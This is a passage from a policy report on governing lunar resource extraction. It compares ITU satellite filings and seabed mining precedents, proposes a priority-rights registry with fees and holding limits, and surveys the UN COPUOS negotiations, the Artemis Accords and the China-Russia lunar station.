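Recording a frequency doesn't make anyone the owner of an orbit. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the geostationary orbit above them, where satellites appear fixed in the sky, but other states rejected the claim. Operators can still keep a good position for decades by replacing ageing satellites. In some frequency bands, governments therefore reserved a geostationary position in advance for every country, including those without satellites.

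Filing costs very little compared with building satellites, so some operators file for systems they may never launch, known as "paper satellites". Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 geostationary positions and planned to lease them. After protests, it settled for six.

Constellations in lower orbits made the problem worse. Under the old rule, described in a document published by the FCC, the American communications regulator, an operator could bring a whole constellation's frequencies into use by putting one satellite in orbit within seven years. In 2019 the ITU's members added deployment milestones for certain bands and services. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, an operator must have 10% of its constellation in orbit within two years of the end of the original seven-year period, 50% within five years and all of it within seven. India had proposed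 a one-year deadline for the first 10%, to make operators prove their commitment sooner.

An operator that misses a milestone keeps part of its filing. Its filed constellation shrinks to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice that number at the second, and the number in orbit at the third.

China's satellite filings will severely test these rules. Cheng and Ma (2026) report in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* that China filed plans for more than 200,000 satellites in about 14 constellations in the last week of December 2025. Two of the constellations would have 96,714 satellites each. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called them the largest on record, although Rwanda had filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. Hill noted in *Weekly Wrap* that the institute behind the two Chinese filings had no website and had registered in China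 only on 30 December. In June 2026, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) put the total at 244,000 and the number of Chinese-made satellites in orbit at between 1,300 and 1,900.

If the milestones apply to one of the two largest constellations, its operator needs one satellite in orbit by the end of 2032, about 9,700 by the end of 2034, about 48,400 by the end of 2037 and all 96,714 by the end of 2039. If the operator had only 2,000 in orbit at the end of 2034, its filing would shrink to 20,000. The milestones will eventually reveal a constellation that exists only on paper, but other operators have to plan around it for years. Fourteen years from filing to full deployment would be far too slow for a mining industry that doubled annually.

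The ITU cannot fine anyone, but operators mostly follow its rules because two satellites that jam each other both lose service. A lunar miner that took ice from a neighbour's site would suffer no such automatic penalty.

### Pioneer investors on the seabed

By 1982 several governments and companies had spent heavily on surveying seabed nodules, and they wanted to secure sites before the International Seabed Authority existed. The law of the sea conference let these "pioneer investors" register their sites with the commission preparing for the authority. To qualify, an investor had to have spent at least $30 million, including at least 10% on locating and surveying the area it wanted. It also needed the sponsorship of a state that had signed the convention.

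Registration gave the investor an exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Greece. The investor could not begin commercial mining until the convention was in force and the authority had approved its plans. It also had to give up half the area in stages over eight years, though it could keep the best ground. India became the first registered pioneer in August 1987, and France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed that December.

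An applicant normally had to survey enough seabed for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The commission gave one part to the investor and reserved the other for the authority's mining company or for developing countries.

Letting the commission choose which part to reserve discourages the applicant from cheating. Suppose a region has 100 units of ore and only the applicant has surveyed it. If the applicant divides the ore evenly, it gets 50 units whichever part the commission reserves. If it instead puts 80 units in one part and 20 in the other, and claims that they are equal, the result depends on how well the commission can tell them apart. If the commission chose by tossing a coin, the applicant would still average 50 units, so it would take on risk without increasing its average. If the commission could identify the richer part 70% of the time, the applicant's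 average would fall to 38.

Applicants gain from cheating only if false data lead the commission to reserve the poorer part more than half the time. They therefore had to submit their survey data for both parts. Independent samples from a few places would make the rule much more reliable.

The reserved areas kept some good seabed from the pioneers, but they helped developing countries less than the negotiators had hoped. The authority's own company has never mined anything. Foreign-backed companies later obtained reserved areas by having developing countries sponsor them, as one company did with Nauru.

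The rule could work for lunar ice if an applicant could find two similar patches, but not for a sunlit rim that has no equal nearby.

### Claims outside the convention

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 convention, so American companies needed another assurance that foreign rivals would stay off their sites. In August 1984 eight countries, including the United States, Britain, West Germany, France and Japan, agreed not to license exploration in areas that another member had already licensed. Companies had settled most of their overlapping claims among themselves the year before, which made the agreement much easier to reach. The United States issued four exploration licences in 1984.

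France and Japan belonged to both systems, but the Soviet Union recognised only the convention's. In 1985 the preparatory commission declared that claims made outside the convention were wholly illegal. Yet in August 1987 the Soviet Union and several Western countries agreed on boundaries between their sites, and the United States accepted them in an exchange of notes. Each side could respect the other's boundaries without conceding that the other's legal system was valid.

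The seabed agreements may be the most useful precedent for the Moon, where rival groups of states are also likely to keep separate lists. Larsen (2021), in *Is There a Legal Path to Commercial Mining on the Moon?*, writes that signatories to the Artemis Accords "simply agree to respect each other's lunar mining activities". That promise doesn't bind China, and Larsen notes that American regulators cannot order a Chinese operator to leave a site that an American company has chosen. The two governments could, however, exchange site boundaries without recognising each other's mining laws. The seabed agreements were never tested by commercial mining, so they are better evidence that rivals can avoid overlapping surveys than that rivals would respect each other's sites once mining became profitable.

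### Priority rights and safety zones in the Hague Building Blocks

The most developed plan for a space registry is in the Hague Building Blocks, which a group of about 30 members and observers from government, industry and academia adopted in November 2019. Luxembourg and the Netherlands put the text before the UN's working group on space resources in their *Elements for an Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles* (2024). The Building Blocks separate three things that people often confuse.

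An operator that registered in an international registry would receive a priority right to search for or recover resources within a maximum area for a maximum time. Other states would recognise the right. The text gives no figures for the area or duration, which would depend on the circumstances of each project.

A resource right would cover material the operator had already extracted. National laws or international agreements could create such rights, and states could recognise those granted by other states.

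A safety zone would protect people and equipment around an operation. It could not impede another operator's free access to any area, but a state could restrict access for a limited time if it gave public notice and reasons. States would consult each other if their zones overlapped.

The Building Blocks also propose an international database, separate from the registry, for advance notice of operations, safety zones and any harmful effects. When an operation ended, the responsible state would report the condition of the site and any equipment left there. Keeping the two separate is sensible because states could open the database while still arguing about priority.

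It is less clear how priority and free access would work together. A rival could presumably drive across a registered site but not dig there. The rival might also want to survey the site by drilling, which could damage the deposit. The treaty would have to specify which activities the priority right excludes.

Safety zones are controversial even without priority rights. Some experts at UN meetings in 2024 called them "de facto appropriation" that favours whoever arrives first, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024). A circular zone with a radius of one kilometre covers about three square kilometres, but one with a radius of five kilometres covers about 79. Landing rockets throw dust a long way, so an operator could have an honest engineering reason for a large zone and still gain control of a whole ridge.

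### The Lunar Ledger in 2026

Open Lunar Foundation, an American non-profit, has already started a notice registry for the Moon. *The Lunar Ledger* (2025), a paper it submitted to the UN's committee on outer space, explains the database. In one of its examples, South Korea's lunar orbiter Danuri triggered 41 high-risk collision warnings in the fifteen months from February 2023, and operators made four manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

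Each entry in the Lunar Ledger must give the mission's name, operator, contact details, type of equipment, location, dates and purpose. Operators can add their radio frequencies, operating radius and plans for disposing of equipment. If an operator does not take part, others can enter its mission from public sources, and the entry is labelled as unverified. The foundation hopes this will push operators to correct their entries. It is a clever way to handle non-members, but outsiders can only enter what they know, so a secret ice survey would not appear.

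Open Lunar Foundation launched the Ledger in Sydney on 30 September 2025. The foundation's *Data sharing is key to a sustainable presence on the Moon* lists six companies that have promised to share data: ispace, Firefly, Astrolab, JAOPS, Dymon and SpaceData. SpaceX is not one of them. In 2026 the Ledger released its first mission dataset, from a small Japanese rover called YAOKI.

The foundation had planned a full public launch for 2026. In October the Ledger was still in private beta, open to operators by invitation, according to Nguyen in *Lunar Ledger API for Mission Control*, a funding proposal from the foundation's staff. The staff planned to finish a tool that would let other software read the records by 31 December. Owners would decide which of their data the public could see.

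Rae Smith-Cohn warns in *The Moon*, a November 2026 post from the Open Lunar Foundation, that the first state to put a nuclear reactor at the lunar south pole could draw a perimeter around it and keep others out. The Ledger would let everyone see the perimeter and the reason for it, but could not make it smaller. Most people the foundation consulted wanted the main system for sharing lunar information to be under the UN, with a faster technical database alongside it. The Ledger could serve well as that database, but it has no authority to decide between competing claims.

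### A minimal priority right

A notice registry would be enough while there are only a few scientific missions. A company that spends years surveying a deposit will want more protection, since a rival could read its entry and land beside it. The table sets out a priority right that would give some protection and leave most of the ground open. The figures are illustrative, and a conference of the parties could adjust them.

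| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | First right to extract one named material. Others may cross the site, study it without digging, or land in an emergency |
| Size | Up to 4 square kilometres per site |
| Limits on holdings | Five sites per owner at each pole, and 10% of the surveyed ice-bearing ground for all companies licensed by one state |
| Reserved areas | The applicant surveys two sites of equal estimated value, and the registry keeps one for latecomers |
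| Annual fee | $100,000 per square kilometre, doubling each year until production starts |
| Work deadlines | Survey equipment on the site within three years, and production within five |
| Shrinkage | After seven years, the site shrinks to twice the area the operator has worked |
| Expiry | 15 years, with no automatic renewal |
| Transfer | No sale before production starts |

Only governments could file, as at the ITU, because the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for their companies. The fee for a site of the maximum size would be $400,000 in the first year and $12.4 million in total over five years. That is small compared with the cost of a mine on the Moon, but expensive for anyone who wants to hold a site without using it. The fees could pay for the registry and for checks on survey data.

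The limits on holdings would do more to protect latecomers. If companies from each of the five states that had soft-landed on the Moon by 2024 reached the 10% limit, half the surveyed ground would still be open to others. That would be true even if all the companies mined efficiently and met every deadline.

A right that expires after 15 years would give lenders some certainty, and most small ice deposits might not last that long. The right should not cover sunlit rims, which need the shorter licences or power-sharing duties suggested earlier. The Building Blocks generally exclude solar energy from their definition of space resources but include it when someone collects it from "unique and scarce locations", so their version of a priority right could extend to the rims.

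### Could AI-run firms flood the registry?

AI systems could study every public map of the lunar poles and write thousands of applications for almost nothing. About 16,000 square kilometres near the south pole are in permanent shadow. If applications were free and the registry did not limit holdings, 4,000 shell companies could claim that whole area in one day by applying for 4 square kilometres each.

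Under the fee schedule above, those claims would cost $1.6 billion in the first year and nearly $50 billion over five years. The first payment would not deter a very rich company that hoped to sell the best sites quickly. The ban on early sales would help, provided that selling the shell company counted as selling its site. The registry would also have to identify who ultimately controlled each applicant. If an AI system ran the company, the registry could trace who had paid the deposit and who would receive the profits. It should reject the application if it could not identify who was in control.

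Ranking claims by order of filing could also cause trouble. When an orbiter's operators published a new ice map, whoever had the fastest AI would claim the best sites within minutes, despite having contributed nothing to the survey. The registry could instead treat all applications filed within a six-month window as simultaneous and draw lots where they overlapped.

American regulators tried lotteries for mobile phone licences in the 1980s and received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators. One group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it for $41 million in 1989. A lunar lottery should therefore admit only applicants that have put down a large deposit and have either surveyed the site or paid for a survey.

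Work deadlines are the hardest test for a speculator to fake, because they require machines on the Moon. But they would become less effective in an industrial explosion, because a company with cheap enough robots could meet every deadline by putting working equipment on each site it claimed. The limits on holdings would then be the only protection left, and states would need to enforce them against a company that was doing what its licence required.

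### Would companies reveal what they had found?

A company cannot claim a deposit without disclosing where it is. If the registry published the location at once, rivals could claim the ground next to it and benefit from a survey they had not paid for. Some companies would prefer to keep a discovery secret until their equipment had landed, which would defeat the purpose of the registry.

Patent law handles a similar problem by giving inventors a temporary exclusive right in return for publishing their inventions. Experts at the UN meetings in 2024 generally thought even private companies should share discoveries of new resources, but they also wanted to protect intellectual property. One of their suggestions was to offer guarantees or priority in exchange for information.

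A registry could let a company reserve its place in the order of claims with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its survey file. The code would not reveal the location, but the company could later use it to prove that the file existed on the date of registration and had not changed since. The company would have to disclose the site within a year or before launching equipment, whichever came first. The survey could stay confidential for three years, as proposed earlier for a framework convention.

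If claims were hidden, a company might spend a year planning a mine on ground that somebody else had already reserved. An operator that had already landed in good faith should therefore take priority over a claim that was still sealed. A speculator could also submit thousands of fingerprints and reveal only those that turned out to be valuable, so each fingerprint should cover a single site, require a full deposit and count towards the limit on holdings.

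A registry would not stop governments from hiding their own activity. A government could register a military base as a research station, much as states give vague descriptions of military satellites in the UN's register. Other states could compare entries with images from lunar orbiters, but these might not show activity underground or inside buildings.

### Is it appropriation by another name?

The non-appropriation rule bars appropriation by use or occupation as well as by claims of sovereignty, and a registrant with the right to keep all other miners off a site for 15 years has much of what an owner would want. The ice may be gone by the time the right expires. A state that never joined the registry could reasonably argue that it was still free to use the site.

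Supporters of a registry can answer that the right would come from an international body, cover one activity and end on a fixed date. States already accept something similar for satellites, where the ITU protects an operator's frequencies without giving it an orbit. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because two miners cannot extract the same ice, while another satellite can usually pass near a protected one or use a different frequency.

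States can also exclude others under existing law without any registry. In 2016, Elvis, Milligan and a colleague described how a state could lay a bare wire about 100 metres long on a sunlit lunar peak and use it as a radio telescope for studying the Sun. Nearby equipment could disturb the telescope, so the state could invoke Article IX's rules on harmful interference to keep others away without claiming the peak. Those rules don't limit the size of the area or how long the telescope could stay. A registry with firm limits on both would leave latecomers better off.

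The objection is strongest if a state grants priority rights through its own national registry and expects everyone else to respect them. It is weaker if many states agree on the limits and an international body applies them to all members equally. The parties could reduce the remaining doubt by declaring in the treaty that a priority right gives no title to the ground and cannot support a later claim. The declaration would not bind states outside the treaty, which could still mine a registered site if they were willing to risk a dispute with its operator.

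## What are governments willing to agree to now?

A registry, like any other way of governing extraction in advance, binds only the states that accept it. Most spacefaring states discuss space resources in a working group of COPUOS, the UN's committee on outer space. The group is drafting non-binding principles and hopes to finish them in 2027. Outside the UN, seventy governments have signed the US-led Artemis Accords, while China and Russia are recruiting partners for a research station on the Moon.

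### The UN working group

COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee announced the working group in June 2021, according to Salmeri, who interviewed its first chair and vice-chair for SpaceWatch.Global. The group's five tasks appear in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (UNOOSA is the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs):

1. Collect information on space resource activities.
2. Study the law that already applies to them.
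3. Assess the benefits of developing that law further.
4. Draft a set of "initial recommended principles".
5. Recommend next steps, which may include new rules or norms.

Only the fourth task has to produce a text for governments to adopt. If COPUOS agrees on the principles in 2027, the General Assembly may adopt them in a resolution.

The group published its first draft in March 2025 and revised it three times that year. July's version, COPUOS's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, begins with the headings that members broadly accepted, then separately lists wording proposed by individual members. Members disagreed even about the preamble. The May 2025 version of the preamble, in COPUOS's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*, has brackets around "exclusively" before "peaceful purposes" and around "responsible"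 before "stewardship".

Steven Freeland, an Australian law professor, now chairs the group. In April 2026 he told the Legal Subcommittee that he and his Egyptian vice-chair would merge the drafts into one by early September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group agreed to meet up to six times before the subcommittee's next session, in April 2027. The first of these meetings took place on 24 September.

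The September draft is much tidier than the earlier ones. Freeland chose between some of the earlier alternatives, combined others and removed the rest (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). Members can still reopen any of it, and they have little time. Two of the group's online meetings in 2025 lasted 90 minutes each. Six meetings of that length would total nine hours, and letting each of the committee's 110 members speak once for three minutes would take five and a half hours.

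### What delegates still dispute

**Appropriation.** The October 2025 draft had an optional paragraph on whether extraction breaks the non-appropriation rule. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes the paragraph's central phrase, that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. The Artemis Accords use the same words. The paragraph also had two bracketed options. One would make the statement subject to other principles, so a mine that broke them might still count as appropriation. The other would extend the statement to cover using resources as well as extracting them.

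One morning in April 2026, 27 delegations spoke about space resources, and the United Nations transcript shows they were far apart on ownership. The American delegate repeated that a company may own resources once it has removed them from the ground. The Russian delegate objected to national laws that legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals. China had circulated its own wording to balance the freedom to use resources against the principle of non-appropriation.

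**Benefit sharing.** The American delegate called it "counterproductive" to discuss sharing the benefits of resources that nobody had yet extracted on a large scale. Brazil wanted to keep every proposed mechanism under discussion. Britain would accept technology transfers only if they were voluntary and mutually agreed.

Canada's delegate tried to distinguish two phrases that people often confuse. Under the Outer Space Treaty, exploration and use are the "province" of all humankind, which Canada takes to mean that everyone may take part. Canada thinks the Moon Agreement's "common heritage" principle does not apply to the many states that are not parties to the agreement.

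**Information.** The Netherlands welcomed stronger wording on publishing scientific results. The United States said it already shares scientific data "as appropriate". These positions are close enough for a deal on sharing scientific data, but that doesn't extend to commercial data such as a company's map of an ice deposit. Brazil wants data sharing to narrow the gap between advanced and newer space programmes.

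**Interference.** Chile accepted that safety zones might be technically justified but feared that they would exclude others in practice, and suggested making them temporary and non-exclusive. Italy wanted more detail on how they would work. Russia opposed any special legal regime for parts of the Moon that someone had developed. Nobody proposed a maximum size, though one would address Chile's concern better than another general assurance.

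Delegates also disagreed about whether the principles should use "shall" or "should". Austria praised the first principle, under which space resource activities "shall be carried out in accordance with international law". Britain wanted "should" throughout, because the principles are non-binding. But states already have a duty to obey international law, and "should" would understate it. To deal with this, Australia, Canada and Britain proposed a sentence in the preamble confirming that the principles neither create obligations nor alter existing ones.

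### Would the principles pause extraction, create a registry or lead to a treaty?

None of the 27 delegations proposed a pause. The Netherlands came closest, suggesting that governments begin with principles on exploring for resources and regulate exploitation as it develops. France wanted to start with scientific research and support for exploration missions, where it saw consensus. Under either approach, extraction could go ahead before the rules for it were written. The principles will be non-binding, so they could only recommend a pause.

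A registry has better prospects. China suggested exploring an "operational registration system" but did not specify whether registering would give an operator priority. The Netherlands called for comprehensive registration of resource activities and for work on priority rights. A recommendation could be enough to set up a registry that only gave notice, because states could submit entries voluntarily.

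The principles could also lead to a treaty, although the group's mandate doesn't require one. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on outer space that included the non-appropriation rule, and just over three years later governments turned most of it into the Outer Space Treaty. Ünüvar thinks the new principles may likewise become the foundations of space resources law. Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), two scholars in Moscow, are less hopeful. In *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, they expect the draft to attract broad support but not to settle the main disagreements. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the rules in the 1963 declaration, but the American government now opposes any new binding agreement on the fundamentals of space activity, so a treaty looks unlikely to follow as quickly this time.

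### How one member can stop a decision

COPUOS decides everything by consensus, without voting, so a proposal passes if no member objects. When Freeland presented his group's report in April, the subcommittee's chair asked whether members endorsed it, saw no objections and declared it decided. Any government can block a text by objecting, and one that dislikes a text can still let it pass by staying silent.

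The committee had 24 members when it became permanent in 1959. If each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, a committee of 24 would reach consensus 79% of the time, and a committee of 110 would reach it 33% of the time. Martinez (2026) argues in *COPUOS at a turning point* that growth has made consensus harder and forced negotiators to weaken what they agree on.

The calculation probably overstates the effect of size, because small states seldom block a text alone. The 2026 dispute over the term "developing countries" was mainly between large powers. In February the United States rejected the term and proposed "countries in special situations". At the June session, members tried several other phrases, but China and several other delegations insisted on keeping explicit references to developing countries.

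By the end of the June session, members had failed to agree on:

- the committee's own report
- the agenda and timetable for 2027
- whether to hold a UN space summit in Vienna in 2027
- a complete work plan for the group on long-term sustainability
- expert recommendations on sharing operators' contact details and checking for collisions

The last failure is especially discouraging for anyone who wants a registry, because the recommendations concerned how to apply guidelines the committee had already adopted by consensus in 2019, and exchanging contact details is about the least a registry could require.

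Martinez gives other reasons for the poor results, including geopolitical tension and the UN's cash shortage. The session lost a day, and some documents arrived only on its last afternoon. More time would have helped with translation but probably not with the dispute over terms.

The same dispute could easily spread to the resource principles. Developing countries want the principles to mention their needs, and the group's mandate calls for activities to be "sustainable", a word the American delegation now dislikes. In April the delegation asked members to talk about "responsible and long-term development" instead, according to the UN transcript. Drafters could borrow from Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which refers to all countries irrespective of their economic or scientific development. The United States has accepted that wording since 1967, but China and its allies might still reject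 it if they regard any substitute as a concession.

### What happens if there is no consensus in 2027?

The committee first needs an agenda. In June it asked Italy, its chair for 2026 and 2027, to negotiate one in time for the General Assembly's session in October. The Legal Subcommittee would then consider the principles in April 2027, and the full committee would consider them that June.

If members still disagree then, they could adopt only the parts they agree on, as the committee did with its guidelines on long-term sustainability. In 2019, after about eight years of work, it adopted 21 guidelines and left out seven on which members could not agree. A partial text on resources might cover scientific results and consultation but omit benefit sharing. Developing countries would have reason to resist this, since they would lose their leverage over the part they care about most.

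They could also extend the working group, but that decision requires consensus too.

The General Assembly can vote, so states could use it to get around COPUOS. In 1982 it adopted principles on direct television broadcasting by satellite after COPUOS had failed to agree. More than a hundred states voted in favour, and 13, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, voted against. The opponents did not accept that a broadcaster needed the receiving country's agreement, and the resolution did little to change their minds. A resolution on space resources would have the same weakness if the states able to mine voted against it.

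If the talks in Vienna fail, governments will probably continue to write their own laws. Saudi Arabia has drafted regulations that cover space resources. Brazil's new space law allows for resource activities, but its delegate said Brazil does not intend to regulate them in detail without a broad international understanding. Brazil would have less reason to wait if the talks failed.

### The Artemis Accords

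The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. They also promise to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction activities, and to use what they learn to help develop international rules. Other clauses cover transparency, emergency help, heritage sites and temporary safety zones.

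The Accords are easy to join because they are non-binding and need no ratification. The United States counted 61 signatories in April 2026, and nine more had signed by July.

The 70 signatories of the Accords make up at most about three-fifths of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty. That is far more support for the American reading of Article II than the four national mining laws provide, but it falls short of agreement among all the parties. Australia and Austria have signed the Accords and also belong to the Moon Agreement, which suggests that they think the two are compatible.

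A signature is also weak evidence that a government agrees with the United States about mining. Germany signed in 2023, but in April 2026 its delegate described celestial bodies as a "global commons" and said that using resources beyond a mission's needs raises important legal questions. Colombia and Argentina have also signed, but both warned about de facto appropriation in the same debate. Countries join partly for a place in NASA's programme, so they might not defend the resource clause if doing so harmed their other interests.

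### The China-led lunar station

In March 2021 China and Russia agreed to build the International Lunar Research Station together. They plan a basic version near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. Chang'e-8, a Chinese lander planned for launch around 2029, will test the use of local materials. By April 2025 China reported that 17 countries and international organisations had joined, along with more than 50 research institutions. Partners include Pakistan, South Africa, Egypt and Venezuela.

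The station is a construction project with a network of cooperation agreements, while the Accords are a statement of principles. China and Russia have published no counterpart to the Accords' clause on extraction. China can therefore join developing countries in stressing non-appropriation and benefit sharing now, and still claim a right to use lunar ice when its own equipment is ready.

Thailand, Senegal and Serbia have joined both groups. But neither the United States nor China has joined the other's group, and American law has restricted NASA's bilateral cooperation with China since 2011. A rule adopted by only one group would leave out either the United States or China, the two operators most likely to land near each other.

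### What governments and companies want

The **United States** wants ownership of extracted material, freedom for its companies, and as few new obligations as possible. Its delegate argued that surveys and early demonstrations must come before widespread use, and that existing treaties are enough for the first missions. It would accept short, high-level principles and intends to draw on its early missions when contributing to them. This approach favors the United States because it expects to run many of the early missions.

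**China** has returned samples from both sides of the Moon and probably expects to become a mining power itself. It benefits from predictable access to good sites and from its position as a champion of developing countries. Its interest in registration may be the most useful opening in the talks, because China would also learn where Americans planned to work.

**Russia** wants to agree on definitions first. Besides minerals, it would count orbits, radio frequencies, energy and the surfaces of celestial bodies as space resources. A definition that wide would bring satellite disputes into a negotiation about mining and slow it down. Russia's latest lunar lander crashed in 2023, so it has less to lose from delay than China or the United States. It also insists on keeping the talks within COPUOS, where it can block any text.

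The **European Union** takes part in COPUOS only as an observer, and its members want different rules. Luxembourg has a mining law and an industry to protect. The Netherlands favours priority rights, and Germany wants special protection for sites of scientific interest. Italy is wary of detailed environmental requirements that might become burdensome. The EU's proposed Space Act deals mainly with safety, resilience and sustainability in orbit, and does not resolve these differences.

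**Developing countries** spoke jointly through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 states. It expressed concern about national mining laws and suggested an international instrument for commercial activities. But its members' interests vary widely. India, which delivered the statement, landed a spacecraft near the lunar south pole in 2023 and signed the Artemis Accords the same year. Iran wants a comprehensive binding framework eventually, while Malaysia prefers gradual steps as technology develops.

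**Mining companies** cannot vote in COPUOS. The United States wants them to contribute more and invited delegates to meet American industry experts during the April session. Russia opposes letting non-governmental groups determine the content of the committee's work. According to the European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice*, investors and companies ask for legal certainty, which helps explain why several countries have passed mining laws. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) warns that companies may miss out on investment without a stable legal basis for ownership.

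How much legal certainty a company needs depends on its customers. Interlune has agreed to sell the US Department of Energy three litres of lunar helium-3 by 2029, and American law can protect its title in that sale without a treaty. A company selling fuel to several countries' spacecraft would benefit more from international recognition of its title. Neither company would welcome a royalty, but both might accept a registry that kept rivals away from their equipment.

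### Is a like-minded coalition better than a universal treaty?

Supporters of smaller groups can argue that they would reach agreement faster. The UN working group will have spent six years on non-binding principles if it finishes on time. A dozen governments could negotiate a binding agreement without a dispute over "developing countries" delaying them, and could include specific distances and deadlines that a committee of 110 would probably remove.

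An agreement among a few countries can also gain members over time. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it now has more than fifty parties. In the April debate, Greece welcomed initiatives such as the Artemis Accords as contributions to wider talks, and Austria described the Accords as complementary to the UN treaties.

The speed of the Accords is a poor guide to how quickly countries would agree on a binding coalition treaty, though, because signatories gave up little. The Antarctic comparison is also limited, because that treaty covered the main rivals from the start. Its twelve original signatories included the Soviet Union and all seven countries with territorial claims.

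Opponents of coalitions worry about the states outside them. South Africa's delegate argued that national laws and bilateral arrangements cannot settle questions that remain contested among states generally. Iran warned that parallel processes would fragment space governance. Russia went further, saying that national laws could make a later international agreement impossible. That claim is too strong, since governments rewrote their incompatible seabed rules in 1994, although it took them more than a decade to get there.

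The Maldives pointed to the recent treaty on biodiversity in the high seas as evidence that universal treaties are achievable. States with no large industry in the high seas contributed substantially to that treaty. The example is encouraging about participation but less so about speed, because discussions at the UN began about two decades before the treaty took effect. The negotiators could also have adopted the text by a two-thirds majority if consensus had failed.

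The General Assembly could call a similar conference on space resources. No single state could block the text there, but the United States or China could still refuse to join, as the main space powers did with the Moon Agreement. A small coalition has a better chance of preventing an early accident if it includes the operators likely to work at the same crater, which for now means both the United States and China. If it excludes one of them, it would mainly coordinate friendly states that were already fairly likely to cooperate.

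### Which devices could win support?

These judgements are inferences from what governments have said and from their interests. Few governments have taken a position on any device by name.

| Device | Likely supporters | Likely opponents | What could change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim moratorium | No government has proposed one in the UN talks | United States, Luxembourg, Japan, United Arab Emirates | Damage to a major scientific site, or American fear that China will mine first |
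| Framework convention | Iran, Argentina, much of the Group of 77 | United States | A near-collision at the south pole, or a new American policy |
| Provisional application | States that already want a treaty | United States and Russia, for a broad treaty | An urgent dispute that needs a narrow agreement |
| Sunset and adaptive clauses | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | States that fear being outvoted, if changes bind everyone | The first commercial shipment to Earth |
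| Registry that gives notice | China, the Netherlands, South Africa, probably the United States | Companies with secret surveys | Money to run it |
| Registry that gives priority | The Netherlands, Luxembourg | Russia, several Latin American governments | Two operators choosing the same site |

Governments are least likely to agree to a general moratorium, because the American government has promised a lasting presence on the Moon and regards local resources as essential to it. The United States could become more open to a moratorium if China seemed likely to start mining first. Protection for a few scientific sites is more realistic, because Germany and the Netherlands already support it and no operator would have to abandon its whole programme.

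The United States opposes a **framework convention**, having said in April that no further binding agreements are needed on fundamental issues. A near-collision between an American lander and a Chinese one might change its position, as might a new administration, although a treaty would still need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Russia might support a convention in principle but prolong the talks over definitions.

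Governments can apply a treaty provisionally only after they have agreed on its text. Russia has good reason to be cautious about doing so after the Yukos awards, and American presidents would avoid applying a broad treaty that senators might later reject. A short US–Chinese agreement on notice and consultation would avoid most of these difficulties, because both governments could carry it out under existing law. The most likely trigger for such an agreement is an incident that alarms both militaries.

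**Review clauses** are the easiest to accept. Britain called a review mechanism essential and said it could be used, for example, if returning resources to Earth for sale became economically viable. Germany and the Netherlands asked for an adaptive approach. But a review inside COPUOS would need consensus to change anything, so any serious dispute would leave the old text in place. Clauses that let a majority bind everyone would face much stronger resistance. So would a sunset clause on ownership, because companies would fear losing their title. Governments might agree to stronger clauses once extraction had produced enough data for them to see which rules were failing.

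A **registry that gives notice** has the widest support, including from governments that agree on little else. South Africa wants prior notification. Since 2024, the United States has sent the UN information about several lunar missions under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, in which states agree to report on their activities as far as feasible. Money may be the biggest immediate obstacle. The Maldives said a planned UN repository for this information is waiting for a budget, and UNOOSA is struggling to keep its existing register of spacecraft up to date. A few governments or a foundation could pay for the repository without waiting for the principles.

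A **registry that gives priority** would be much harder to agree on. Chile already worries that safety zones will exclude others in practice, and Argentina wants to ensure that safety measures do not amount to de facto appropriation. A priority registry would go further, because it would give one miner the right to keep others out. Colombia fears that extraction itself could concentrate resources among the most capable operators, and Russia would probably object for the same reason. Support could grow once two operators had picked the same sunlit rim, since each would then see what it might lose without a rule. But by then the operator that expected to arrive first would have less reason to agree.

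## Would the rules hold once extraction paid?

A government that accepts a rule while nobody is mining can still break it, or leave the agreement, once its companies have something to gain. Its choice depends on how large that gain is, how soon others respond, and how much their response would harm it.

### When does breaking the rules pay?

Suppose states A and B have mines at the same lunar crater and have agreed to limit how much ground they close off and how much ice they take. Each year, each state either keeps to the limits or ignores them. The table shows what a year is worth to each state in invented units, with A's value first.

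| | B keeps the rules | B breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rules** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the rules** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single year, A does better by breaking the rules whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps them, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks them. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1, though each would get 3 if both kept the rules. A penalty of more than 2 units would make both keep the rules. But if mining became ten times as profitable, the penalty would have to exceed 20, so a fine that deters a pilot mine may not deter a large one.

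Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by breaking the rules. Suppose B keeps the rules until A breaks them, then ignores them from then on. Let *d* be the weight A gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping the rules is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking them is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping them is at least as good if *d* is 0.5 or more. Few governments give next year less than half the weight of this year, unless they expect the agreement to collapse anyway.

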